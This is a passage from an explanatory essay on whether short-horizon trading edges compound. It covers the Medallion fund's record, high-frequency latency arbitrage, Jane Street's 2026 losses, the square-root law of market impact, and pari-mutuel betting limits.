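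Medallion's annual returns before fees, as reported by Zuckerman, have a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about 2. This ratio understates how reliable the fund was, because much of the variation came from unusually good years. Medallion made 128 per cent before fees in 2000 and 152 per cent in 2008, when most investors were losing money.

Medallion's average return of 66 per cent a year overstates its compound growth, because its returns varied from year to year. A fund that gains 100 per cent one year and 32 per cent the next averages 66 per cent, but grows only as much as a fund that gains about 62 per cent in both years. Cornell calculates that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988 would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees and with all profits reinvested, which is a compound rate of 63.3 per cent a year.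 Going by Zuckerman's figures, the compound rate after fees was about 38 per cent, which would have turned $100 into about $2 million.

Cornell compares Medallion with an imaginary investor who always knows whether American shares will beat Treasury bills over the coming month, and moves all their money accordingly. By the end of 2018, this investor would have turned $100 into $331,288, while someone who simply held the shares would have had $1,910. Medallion was often wrong about individual trades, but it made about 1,200 times as much as the imaginary investor. The comparison overstates Medallion's advantage, because the imaginary investor never borrows, even though they could safely borrow a great deal with perfect foresight. But it shows how much a forecaster can gain from making many uncertain short-term bets instead of one perfect bet a month.

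Fewer figures have come out since Zuckerman's book. Fortune (2024) reports that Medallion gained 76 per cent in 2020. The newest annual figure, which Hedgeweek attributes to a LinkedIn post by Zuckerman, is a gain of 30 per cent in 2024 on about $12 billion. It is unclear whether these returns are before or after fees. If the 2024 return is after fees, it is a little below the fund's average. If it is before fees, it is lower than in any year from 1990 to 2018, and might be a sign that the edge is shrinking.

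### What full compounding would have produced

If Medallion had started with $100 million and reinvested everything at Cornell's rate, it would have held about $399 trillion by the end of 2018, more than four times the world's economic output that year. That is nearly 4,000 times the fund's actual trading profits over the same 31 years, which were about $104.5 billion according to Zuckerman's table.

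The difference arose because Renaissance stopped the fund from growing. Simons believed that the fund's algorithms would not work if it became too large, since large trades move prices. Fortune reports that he stopped taking new money in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005, and returned profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion. At Cornell's rate, $100 million would have passed $10 billion in 1997.

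The effect of the payouts is clearest after 2010. Medallion earned more than 29 per cent after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018 but stayed at about $10 billion, according to Institutional Investor. If it had kept its profits and gone on earning even 29 per cent a year, it would have grown almost tenfold. Its annual trading profit, a better measure of its success than its percentage return, rose from about $4.4 billion in 2006 to $7.6 billion in 2018 in Zuckerman's table, which is less than 5 per cent a year.

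The owners could invest the payouts elsewhere but, as Morningstar observes, other investments would probably earn much less than Medallion. Suppose a group of insiders has $10 billion in a fund that earns 66 per cent a year and pays out all its profits. At first their wealth grows at the same rate. Once they have another $90 billion in ordinary investments, the fund's $6.6 billion a year adds only 6.6 per cent to their wealth, and that percentage keeps falling as they get richer. Even so, Simons had more than $31 billion when he died in 2024.

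Renaissance employees can put some of their money into the firm's slower funds. According to Institutional Investor, one fund for employees, the Kaleidoscope Fund, invests in Medallion and in both of the firm's main funds for outsiders.

### The firm's slower funds

Those two funds are the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) and the Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA). They come from the same firm as Medallion but hold positions for longer and accept far more money. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025) reports that RIEF managed nearly $36 billion at the beginning of 2020 and RIDA $15 billion. A third fund, which later merged into RIDA, had $14.3 billion. Together the three funds were more than six times the size of Medallion.

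RIEF trades shares and derivatives around the world. It aims to beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies over the long term, with less volatility than the index and limited exposure to its movements. Its expected leverage is about 2.5 to 1. RIDA aims to profit from what YCharts calls "long-term market inefficiencies", and targets annual volatility of 8 to 16 per cent.

| Year | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
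|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% (Morningstar) or 35.6% (Zuckerman), after fees | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% before fees, 40% after | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 76% | double-digit loss | double-digit loss |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| 2026, to the end of October | not public | 12.3% | 22.4% |

The gap was large in 2020. In March, as the pandemic hit markets, RIEF fell 17 per cent and RIDA 13 per cent. The Wealth Advisor (2021) reports that all three outside funds had their worst year and kept losing money in the first quarter of 2021. Investors withdrew a net $10.1 billion from them in the five months to the end of April.

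The outside funds have done better since, but their returns are still erratic. RIEF was up by almost 12 per cent in the first two months of 2025. Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, reports that the fund gained 12.65 per cent that November but was still up only 2.34 per cent for the year, so it must have been down by about 9 per cent at the end of October. In October 2026, RIEF gained 6 per cent and RIDA 4.6 per cent while many hedge funds lost money, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

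Medallion's shorter horizon may not explain the whole difference. The slower funds belong to the same firm, so clever staff, good computers and a secretive culture are not enough to produce Medallion's returns. Grinold's law also gives a reason to expect horizon to matter. A fund that replaces its positions every week instead of every quarter makes thirteen times as many bets, so its information ratio would be about 3.6 times as high if the bets were independent and the forecasts equally good.

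But the funds differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of time horizon. Medallion is smaller, so its trades move prices less. Its employees own it, which gives them a reason to save their best ideas for it. It has also used far more leverage. If Medallion had borrowed at RIEF's ratio of 2.5 to 1 instead of 12.5 to 1, its average return of 66 per cent before fees would have been about 13 per cent, which RIEF has beaten in good years. Medallion may be more unusual for the steadiness of its returns, which makes so much borrowing possible. One would expect steady returns from a fund that makes a very large number of short bets. But a small fund with long horizons and the same staff would be a much better test of whether horizon explains the difference, and no such fund exists.

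### How far to trust the record

Nobody outside the firm has published audited returns for Medallion, and the available figures don't always agree. Morningstar's figure for 2016 is about ten percentage points lower than Zuckerman's. In 2017 Morningstar put the fund's size at $3.5 billion, while other accounts put it at about $10 billion. The CFA Institute review gives the average return before fees as 69 per cent instead of 66. Comparisons with other funds often mix returns before and after fees. Institutional Investor compares Medallion's 76 per cent return for 2018 with the much lower returns of RIEF and RIDA, but that figure is before fees, and Medallion's investors earned about 40 per cent after fees.

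These errors are too small to change the general picture, which the tax case supports. The Senate found $34 billion of income in the basket options alone, and people are unlikely to pay billions of dollars in tax on profits they didn't make. The exact percentages are less certain than the fact that the fund made tens of billions of dollars.

Luck is also a poor explanation, mainly because the returns are so large. The absence of losing years is weaker evidence than it seems. A fund with a three-in-four chance of making money each year would go 31 years without a loss about once in 7,500 attempts, and there have been thousands of hedge funds. Hidden risk of the kind that ruined Long-Term Capital Management seems unlikely too, since Medallion did unusually well in crises. Medallion shows that an edge over short periods can last for decades, but because people study it for its success, it is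 little evidence of how often that happens. Institutional Investor notes that other quantitative funds have tried and failed to match it.

Cornell found no convincing explanation for the returns. He wrote that even if Medallion was simply better at trading than any other fund, returns this large stretched that explanation "to the limit". Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, replies that Cornell was puzzled because he assumed that human reason must be able to explain how an investor makes money. Calvello points to AI systems that learn without human data or expertise, and suggests that investing could also go beyond human understanding. His argument fits Renaissance's willingness to trade on signals it could not explain, but it does not explain Medallion well, because people chose and cleaned the data, tested the signals and built the model. At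 least once, Simons also overrode the system and sold in a panic.

Others find the returns less mysterious. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that the overlooked factor was "ample and cheap leverage", which lenders provide to a fund with consistent returns. Harvey emphasised low trading costs, the limit on the fund's size, and the fund's success in keeping its secrets because few employees leave. Employees have a strong reason to stay because they can invest in Medallion. That access is so valuable that the firm settled a lawsuit with David Magerman, whom it had fired after he objected to Mercer's politics, by letting him invest in the fund.

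Simons said that Renaissance profited from people like "the manager of a global hedge fund who is guessing on a frequent basis" about French bonds. One of his colleagues said, "It's a lot of dentists." Medallion's profits averaged about $3.4 billion a year over 31 years and came from many markets around the world. Losses on that scale were spread over so many traders that any one of them would find it hard to notice their share.

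A hedge fund consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper for Institutional Investor thought the puzzle came from comparing Medallion with the wrong things, and suggested judging it against firms such as Hudson River Trading, a computerised trading firm that by 2014 accounted for about 5 per cent of all trading in American shares. The consultant considered Medallion a technology business that needs some capital, but not a lot. A successful software company can earn enormous profits relative to the money its founders put in, but that doesn't mean it could earn the same rate on a trillion dollars. This seems the best of the replies, because it explains both the high percentage return and the yearly payouts.

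## High-frequency trading: profit from being first

High-frequency trading firms trade on much shorter horizons than Medallion. Their computers send and cancel orders within millionths of a second, and they often close a position within seconds. If short horizons and many bets were enough, these firms should have compounded faster than anyone. Their profits have been very steady, but they come partly from reacting first to public news, which depends more on speed than on prediction.

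The firms' two main sources of trading profit are market making, which earns the bid-ask spread, and latency arbitrage, which is trading against a quote that has just gone out of date. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it.

### Market making

Suppose a market maker bids $50.00 for a share and offers to sell at $50.02. One customer sells it 100 shares and another buys 100, so it earns 2 cents a share, or $2. Measured against the midpoint of $50.01, each trade earns 1 cent a share.

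Now suppose the buyer knows the price is about to rise. The buyer takes 100 shares at $50.02, and a moment later the bid is $50.05 and the ask is $50.07. The market maker has sold shares for $50.02 that are now worth about $50.06, so it has lost about 4 cents a share and needs four ordinary trades to make up for this one. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the people most eager to trade at a price are often those who know it is wrong.

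If one customer in five is informed in this way, the market maker just breaks even. If only one in ten is, it can break even with a spread of 1 cent and take business from its rivals. A market maker therefore profits from predicting the next second slightly better, even if it never bets on where prices are going, because it can withdraw a quote or offset a position in time.

Virtu Financial, a large American market maker, describes its business in similar terms. In *Amendment No. 4* (2015), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, the firm reports that it quotes prices in more than 11,000 securities and other instruments in 34 countries. It tries to offset each position almost instantly, and it denies doing the "predictive, momentum and signal trading" that many other firms do.

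### Latency arbitrage

Suppose a stock trades on two exchanges, and a large buyer on the first pushes the bid to $50.05. On the second, a market maker is still offering 100 shares at $50.02. A computer that monitors both exchanges can buy at $50.02 and sell at $50.05, making 3 cents a share, or $3 before fees. Traders call this sniping a stale quote.

Several firms see the opportunity at almost the same moment and send orders to buy, while the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first buyer in the queue gets all 100 shares unless the cancellation is ahead of it.

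The same thing happens between securities whose prices move together. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, quotes for related funds and shares around the world are briefly out of date. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim estimated in 2015 that exploiting this delay between the futures and just one fund that tracks the same index was worth about $75 million a year.

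In their model, even a fast market maker cannot reliably avoid being sniped. If six equally fast firms are watching a share and one of them has posted the quote, the other five will try to hit it when news arrives. The market maker's cancellation gets there first only about one time in six, so it has to charge everyone a wider spread to cover its losses the other five times.

### One losing day in 1,238

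When Virtu filed to sell shares to the public in March 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of the 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. Later versions of the filing reported one losing day in 1,278 and then one in 1,485.

Virtu achieved this even though it closed only 49 per cent of its positions at a profit in 2014. Its average gain must have been larger than its average loss, or many of the other positions must have broken even. The firm made about 5.3 million trades a day that year, and its trading income, by its own adjusted measure, was $435 million, or about 33 cents a trade.

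The steadiness comes mostly from the number of trades. A chart in Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) shows that the firm made between $0.8 million and $2 million on about 87 per cent of days. The daily average was roughly $1.6 million and the standard deviation roughly $0.5 million, so zero was about three standard deviations below the average. If daily results followed a bell curve, the firm would lose money about once in a thousand days, which is close to what happened.

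A tiny edge can produce such a record. Someone who made 3.2 million independent even-money bets a day, about as many as Virtu's daily trades in early 2014, would get the same result by winning 50.09 per cent of them. Virtu's trades are not independent, so its true edge per trade was probably larger. Hedging and trading in many markets also helped.

Virtu's adjusted trading income grew by 13 per cent in 2013 and 5 per cent in 2014. The Kelly formula would imply absurdly fast growth if Virtu could have raised its stakes along with its wealth. But a market maker's income depends mainly on how much other people want to trade, which it can't increase by having more money. Virtu is therefore very good evidence that small edges add up, and also that a nearly riskless business doesn't necessarily compound.

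### Counting the races

For a long time nobody knew how much latency arbitrage was worth, because ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this with London Stock Exchange data that included failed messages. Britain's financial regulator obtained the data, about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

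They counted an event as a race if at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window was typically about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500. They found 537 races a day in a typical large company's shares. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within even the longest window.

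Races occurred about once a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Light travels about 1.5 kilometres in 5 microseconds, which helps explain why firms pay for microwave links and for space next to exchanges, or even on their roofs. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

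Races for a typical FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in those companies. The average race was worth about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. Racing is therefore much safer than a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning, though not risk-free.

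The six most successful firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses. Even the leading firm lost often, winning 21 per cent of races and being the first loser in another 18 per cent. Four of the six were mainly snipers, and most of the quotes that racers hit belonged to traders outside the top six.

The estimated amount of latency arbitrage depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race, so Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with different time windows.

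| Window | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Average profit per race, all shares | Share of all trading | Saving in trading costs if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | £1.58 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200) | 537 | £1.85 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | £1.91 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | £2.09 | 44% | 42% |

The last column shows how much less other investors would pay to trade if market makers did not have to charge for the risk of being sniped. With the longest window, 3 milliseconds, some of the losers are probably just slow firms, but the researchers and the industry contacts they consulted still thought that limit was reasonable.

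The researchers estimate that latency arbitrage was worth about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is much less certain than the British one, because they assume that the relationship between race profits and trading volume in London holds everywhere else. The global figure also excludes futures, currencies, bonds and options.

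### A prize for rank

Better forecasts are of little use when firms are racing to make the same trade. In the example of the two exchanges, every fast firm knows that a share on offer at $50.02 can be sold for $50.05, so a more accurate estimate of the company's value doesn't help. The fastest firm earns the whole $3, whether it leads by 5 microseconds or a full second, and the second-fastest gets nothing.

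Evidence from Sweden fits this. Aquilina and colleagues report that Matthew Baron and co-authors (2019) found significantly larger profits at relatively faster high-frequency firms. The 2019 study did not estimate how much of the profit came from latency arbitrage. Speed also helps with market making, so the Swedish result covers more than latency arbitrage.

Because only rank matters, a very small advantage can win a large share of the money. Races support this part of the compounding thesis best. But the total profit available does not grow as firms get faster. It depends on how often prices jump and how many stale quotes remain when they do. In London, daily trading volume alone accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in daily race profits. The leading firm won about a fifth of the races, so even winning every race would have raised its race profits only about fivefold.

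Rivals can also buy speed. Around 2010, firms measured their races in milliseconds, but about a decade later they were using microseconds or even nanoseconds. A firm that hadn't become faster would have lost nearly every race, while those that kept up had to spend more to compete for much the same profits. Budish, Cramton and Shim call this a socially wasteful arms race.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

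Traders can profit from being first because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions instead, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price.

Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second. When the price jumps on the first exchange, the market maker on the second usually has plenty of time to withdraw its $50.02 offer. If it doesn't, all the firms that want the shares compete in the same auction and can win only by bidding more. Competition pushes the price up towards $50.05, so most of the gain goes to the market maker instead of the fastest buyer. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

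A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange deliberately delays some messages. If it delays orders that would hit a standing quote but processes cancellations at once, a market maker can cancel the quote before snipers trade against it. Delaying every message equally would not change the order in which they arrive. But favouring cancellations also lets market makers back out of trades with ordinary customers whose orders are waiting. Several exchanges, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, have proposed speed bumps, but regulators have not agreed on whether any intervention is appropriate.

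Under either change, traders could still profit from knowing something that others do not. In the researchers' model, market makers in a batch auction still lose money to traders with private information, and still charge a spread to cover those losses. A firm with more accurate predictions could therefore keep much of its profit under rules that would ruin a firm that relies only on speed.

### Jane Street's record revenue and its $15 billion loss

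Trading firms now earn far more than latency arbitrage in shares could provide. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that Jane Street, a New York market maker, had trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025. This was a Wall Street record, ahead of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and about eight times the central estimate for all latency-arbitrage races in shares worldwide. Jane Street's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $16.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*.

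Virtu is much smaller, but it has also grown. Virtu Financial's *Virtu Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports trading income of $856.7 million for the quarter, more than the $685.2 million the firm earned in all of 2014. Part of the increase came from buying other firms, so it doesn't show exactly how fast the original business grew.

In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade. Reports differed at first on the cause. *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributed the whole loss to Jane Street's exposure to the hedge fund Situational Awareness. The fund, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had bet heavily on AI-related shares. When those shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it sold much of its portfolio to Ken Griffin's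 Citadel.

Doherty and colleagues attribute only part of the loss to the fund and say that bets on Asian shares also went wrong. A Jane Street memo supports this. According to *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the firm wrote that it also had losses on Asian shares unrelated to AI, and that it lost largely on the same group of trades that had done very well in the second quarter. Most likely, several large positions that the firm had held for weeks or longer fell together.

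The loss does not seem to have come from high-frequency trading. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told staff that the firm had kept improving its short-horizon strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". The firm had an interest in reassuring people, because it was selling $14.6 billion of bonds to refinance its debts. If its short-term trading did make money in July, its other positions must have lost more than $15 billion.

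Jane Street's published revenue figures do not separate gains on long-term investments from profits on short-term trading, so not all of that revenue should be treated as profit from short-term prediction. Even after the July loss, the firm's trading revenue for 2026 had passed $40 billion by mid-August, so it must have brought in about $55 billion in the rest of that period. Some of that $55 billion was a temporary gain on the positions that fell in July. The firm told staff that its stake in Situational Awareness was now flat for the year, so the fund contributed almost nothing to the $40 billion. But Jane Street also invested early in the AI developer Anthropic and the computing company CoreWeave, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the $40 billion came from such holdings.

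Other firms have kept closer to short-term trading. *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, contrasts Jane Street with Citadel Securities, which focuses more on market making to limit such swings.

Jane Street comes closer than Medallion to fitting the compounding thesis. It trades its own money, and Batty described a large increase in its trading capital during 2026. Jane Street has put part of that money into investments that pay off over months or years, perhaps because its fast strategies could not use it all. A firm can use short-term profits to buy large stakes in other businesses, including AI companies. But a lead of a few microseconds does not protect the value of those stakes, and in July Jane Street lost more on its slower positions than most trading firms earn in a year.

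## Market impact and the limit on how much an edge can earn

Medallion and Jane Street both seem to have made more money than they can profitably put into their best short-term trades. The main obstacle is market impact, which is how far a trader's own order moves the price against the trader. A trader earns the full edge from a forecast only on a very small order. As the order grows, each additional share costs more, until buying another would earn nothing.

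### Why buying raises the price

Some of the impact is visible in the current offers. If 100 shares are on offer at $50.02 and another 100 at each cent above that, a trader who wants 1,000 at once has to pay $50.11 for the last 100. Waiting for new offers only partly avoids this, because sellers raise their prices when they notice steady buying.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the classic account of why trades move prices. The model has an insider who knows what a share will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the net total of everyone's orders. When buying exceeds selling, the insider may be behind it, so the market makers raise the price to their best estimate of the share's value given that total.

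In equilibrium the price rises in proportion to net buying. In the notation of Kyle (2023), a later summary of the model, the rise per share bought is

λ = ½ × σF / σU,

where σF is the uncertainty about the share's value and σU is the typical size of the noise traders' net orders, both as standard deviations. Suppose these are $1 and 10,000 shares. Every 100 shares of net buying then raises the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the share is worth $1 more than its price does best to buy 10,000 shares. That raises the price by 50 cents on average and leaves a profit of $5,000. Buying 20,000 would raise it by the full dollar and earn nothing.

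If the insider knew the share was worth $2 more, the best order would be 20,000 shares and the profit $20,000, so doubling the edge quadruples the profit. Doubling noise trading would let the insider trade twice as much at the same prices, and so double the profit. The insider's wealth does not appear in the formula. Trading gradually doesn't remove the limit either. When Kyle lets the insider trade many times, the price absorbs the information bit by bit, and by the end of trading it reflects everything the insider knew.

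### The square-root law

Real orders also move prices more when they are larger, but less than proportionally. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones and execute them over minutes or hours. For the order as a whole, the usual finding is the square-root law:

impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume),

where c is a constant that is usually close to 1. If a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and c is 1, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2 per cent. An order four times as large moves it by 0.4 per cent. Compared with a proportional rule, the law makes large orders cheaper and small ones surprisingly expensive.

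Most early tests relied on the private records of particular hedge funds, whose trading may not be typical. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) instead used a record of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with labels that identify the account. They treated a run of purchases (or sales) by the same account as one large order and measured how far the price moved during it. They split the data into two periods at an upgrade to the exchange's systems, giving 2,299 samples, each covering one heavily traded stock in one period.

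The estimated exponent averages 0.489 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.071. An exponent of 0.5 would be an exact square root, and 1 would mean proportional impact. In simulated trading where the square root held exactly, the same method also produced an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all of the deviation from 0.5 comes from limited sample size. The constant c averages 0.84. Exponents estimated separately for each of 1,293 active accounts average 0.493, with more scatter.

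Market impact is a real cost to a trader only if orders cause price movements rather than merely anticipate them. Prices typically move in proportion to the square root of time, so if traders who forecast further ahead also place larger orders, a square-root pattern would appear even if the orders had no effect on the price. In *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the hedge fund firm Capital Fund Management, argues that the Tokyo results rule out this explanation because the square-root law holds for informed and uninformed traders alike. He concludes that the law has a mechanical origin.

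Follow-up work supports him. In *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025), researchers shuffled the account labels at random, so the "orders" they reconstructed belonged to no real trader, and the law still held. They also simulated a market and found that orders reconstructed from anonymous data can give a realistic estimate of impact if the rule for grouping the trades is well chosen.

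Account labels are hard to get for American data, so Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used 178 days of anonymous trading in Apple shares and treated stretches in which buying or selling clearly dominated as single orders. The first 20 days yielded 1,012 such orders. The estimated exponent is 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which is enough to reject proportional impact but little more. Since a stretch of buying may combine several traders' orders, Vasaikar puts c between 0.34 and 0.69. The shuffling result also weakens the Apple test, because if orders that no actual trader placed follow the law, finding it in reconstructed orders is little evidence of what any one trader pays.

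Nobody has fully explained the square-root law. Bouchaud's theory is that more sellers come forward as a buyer pushes the price up, but he concedes that it predicts impact proportional to order size for orders up to hundreds of times larger than the data allow. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), he notes that the law held in the Bitcoin market of 2013, where market makers competed much less, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on that competition. In the simulations of *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the law holds only when traders split their orders and new offers replace the ones they use up. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes another recent derivation, which assumes that an order's average impact is as large as the price's random fluctuations. Traders can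 use the law without an explanation, but the lack of one makes it harder to predict when the law might fail.

### The most profitable order

The law makes it possible to calculate how much a forecast is worth. Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by a fraction a. The share has daily volatility s and daily volume V, and the trader buys Q dollars' worth. The last share then costs cs√(Q/V) more than the first, as a fraction of the price. Because impact also builds up along a square-root curve while the order is under way, the average share costs two thirds of that amount extra. The expected profit is

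profit = Q × (a − ⅔cs√(Q/V)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives cs√(Q/V) = a. The trader should keep buying until the order has pushed the price up by the whole of the predicted move. It follows that

best order = V × (a/cs)²

greatest profit = V × a³ / (3c²s²).

At the most profitable order size, impact takes two thirds of the predicted gain and the trader keeps one third. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) gives the same split in a fuller model where impact fades over time, and the best order size there also grows with the square of the predicted gain.

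Suppose a stock has a daily trading volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2 per cent, and c is 1. A trader who correctly expects a rise of 0.1 per cent should buy $2.5 million worth, or 0.25 per cent of the day's volume, and can expect to make about $833. A trader with a thousand times as much money would also expect to make about $833.

Doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the best order is four times as large and each dollar in it earns twice as much. A predicted rise of 0.2 per cent would justify a $10 million order and earn about $6,667. Better prediction is worth even more to a trader limited by market impact than to a small trader who can still compound, whose growth under the Kelly criterion depends on the square of the edge. A firm whose forecasts are 10 per cent better than a rival's could earn a third more from the same stock, if neither firm's trades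 affected the other's prices.

Trading too much does more harm than trading too little, as with Kelly betting. In this model, an order half the optimal size earns 79 per cent of the maximum profit, while an order twice the optimal size earns 34 per cent. At 2.25 times the optimal size, the profit is zero. Because the optimal size is proportional to the square of the edge, a trader who overestimates the edge by 50 per cent will place an order of that size.

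Overestimating how quickly price impact fades is also worse than underestimating it, because it can turn a good forecast into a loss rather than just reduce the profit. Either error is hard to detect with ordinary statistics. Hey and colleagues fitted their model to about 190,000 futures orders that Capital Fund Management placed between 2012 and 2022, and found an exponent of 0.48. Getting the speed of fading wrong by a factor of ten made the model's fit to price movements less than 2 per cent worse.

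The $833 is also too high, because the calculation leaves out several costs. If the spread and fees use up a fifth of the predicted move, the profit falls by about half. The trader also has to sell the shares, and if selling has the same impact as buying, the most profitable order shrinks to $625,000 and the profit to about $208, before the spread and fees.

Trading the same stock repeatedly adds a further cost, because a trader who buys again before the first order's impact has faded starts from a higher price. In data from Capital Fund Management, some of the impact appears to fade within hours. But in another column, *Markets never forget*, Bouchaud writes that the impact takes days or weeks to finish declining and does not disappear entirely.

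This persistence can also make a growing fund look better than it is. While money is flowing in, the fund's purchases push up the prices of what it already owns, which raises its reported returns. Bouchaud and his colleagues found that such flows largely determine the performance of some exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange), especially those with hard-to-sell holdings. Good performance attracts more money until the flows reverse, when prices can fall sharply. Returns earned while a fund is growing may therefore reflect the impact of its own purchases rather than a predictive edge.

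### From exponential growth to a steady income

Consider a fund that trades many stocks and enlarges every order in line with its capital. When the fund is tiny, it earns 60 per cent a year. By the square-root law, the share that impact takes grows with the square root of the fund's size, and reaches two thirds at capacity, the amount of capital beyond which the strategy earns no additional profit. If capacity is $10 billion, the fund's annual return is

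60% − 40% × √(capital / $10 billion).

At $10 billion the fund earns 20 per cent, or $2 billion, which is the most it can earn in a year. The table shows the fund over time, starting with $100 million, with any money above $10 billion left idle.

| Year | Wealth | Wealth if there were no impact | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 56% |
| 5 | $0.85 billion | $1.05 billion | 48% |
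| 10 | $5.0 billion | $11 billion | 32% |
| 15 | $14 billion | $115 billion | 14% |
| 20 | $24 billion | $1.2 trillion | 8% |
| 30 | $44 billion | $133 trillion | 5% |

For the first five years, this fund's wealth grows almost exponentially, much like that of a fund that would eventually own everything. It reaches its capacity of $10 billion in the thirteenth year and then grows by only $2 billion a year, although its forecasts are as good as ever. Growth slows well before the fund reaches capacity, since it already makes half of its maximum profit with $2.5 billion, a quarter of its capacity.

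Borrowing doesn't raise the limit, because impact depends on the size of the positions and not on who paid for them. A leveraged fund reaches the limit with less of its own money. Impact also changes the Kelly criterion, under which rich and poor bettors should stake the same fraction of their wealth. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), which tests a strategy for gold futures, gives a growth formula in which the expected gain rises in proportion to the position, the cost of impact with its 3/2 power and the penalty for volatility with its square. Since a given fraction of a larger fortune is a larger order, the best fraction falls as the trader gets richer.

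Dominance depends on growing faster than everyone else, so the straight-line phase matters most. Suppose the fund's surplus and everybody else's money both earn 5 per cent a year. The $10 billion in the strategy earns $1.5 billion a year more than it would elsewhere. At 5 per cent, an extra $1.5 billion every year forever is worth the same as a single payment of $30 billion now. So even an edge that nobody ever copied would raise its owners' share of the world's wealth by only a limited amount.

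That conclusion depends on the limit staying fixed. In the formula, capacity rises with trading volume, so a fund's profits can grow with its markets. If volume grew as fast as everyone's wealth, the owners' share would rise by a constant amount each year. Medallion's annual profit has grown slowly, which looks more like the result of a strategy that grows with its markets than of one that compounds.

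### Bill Benter and the Hong Kong betting pools

At a racetrack with pooled betting, a gambler can see their own market impact on the odds board. All the bets on a race go into a pool, the operator takes a commission, and the people who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. Every dollar bet on a horse therefore lowers the payout per dollar for everyone who backed it, including the person who placed the bet.

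Suppose a pool holds $1 million, of which $200,000 is on one horse, and the operator takes 17 per cent. A dollar on that horse would pay $4.15 if it won. If a gambler correctly believes that the horse has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a very small bet has an edge of 24.5 per cent. A bet of about $30,000 lowers the payout enough to cut the edge to 11 per cent, but it has the highest expected gain, about $3,450. A bet of $65,000 lowers the payout enough to eliminate the edge.

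Benter (1994), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, makes the same point about a bettor with infinite wealth, whose most profitable bet would still be finite. Bill Benter was a professional card counter who left college to play blackjack and later built a computer model of Hong Kong's horse races. According to the Business Standard's *The gambler who cracked the horse-racing code*, he and a partner, Alan Woods, lost $120,000 of their $150,000 in the first season, which ended in 1986. Benter came back alone in 1988 and won about $600,000 in a year.

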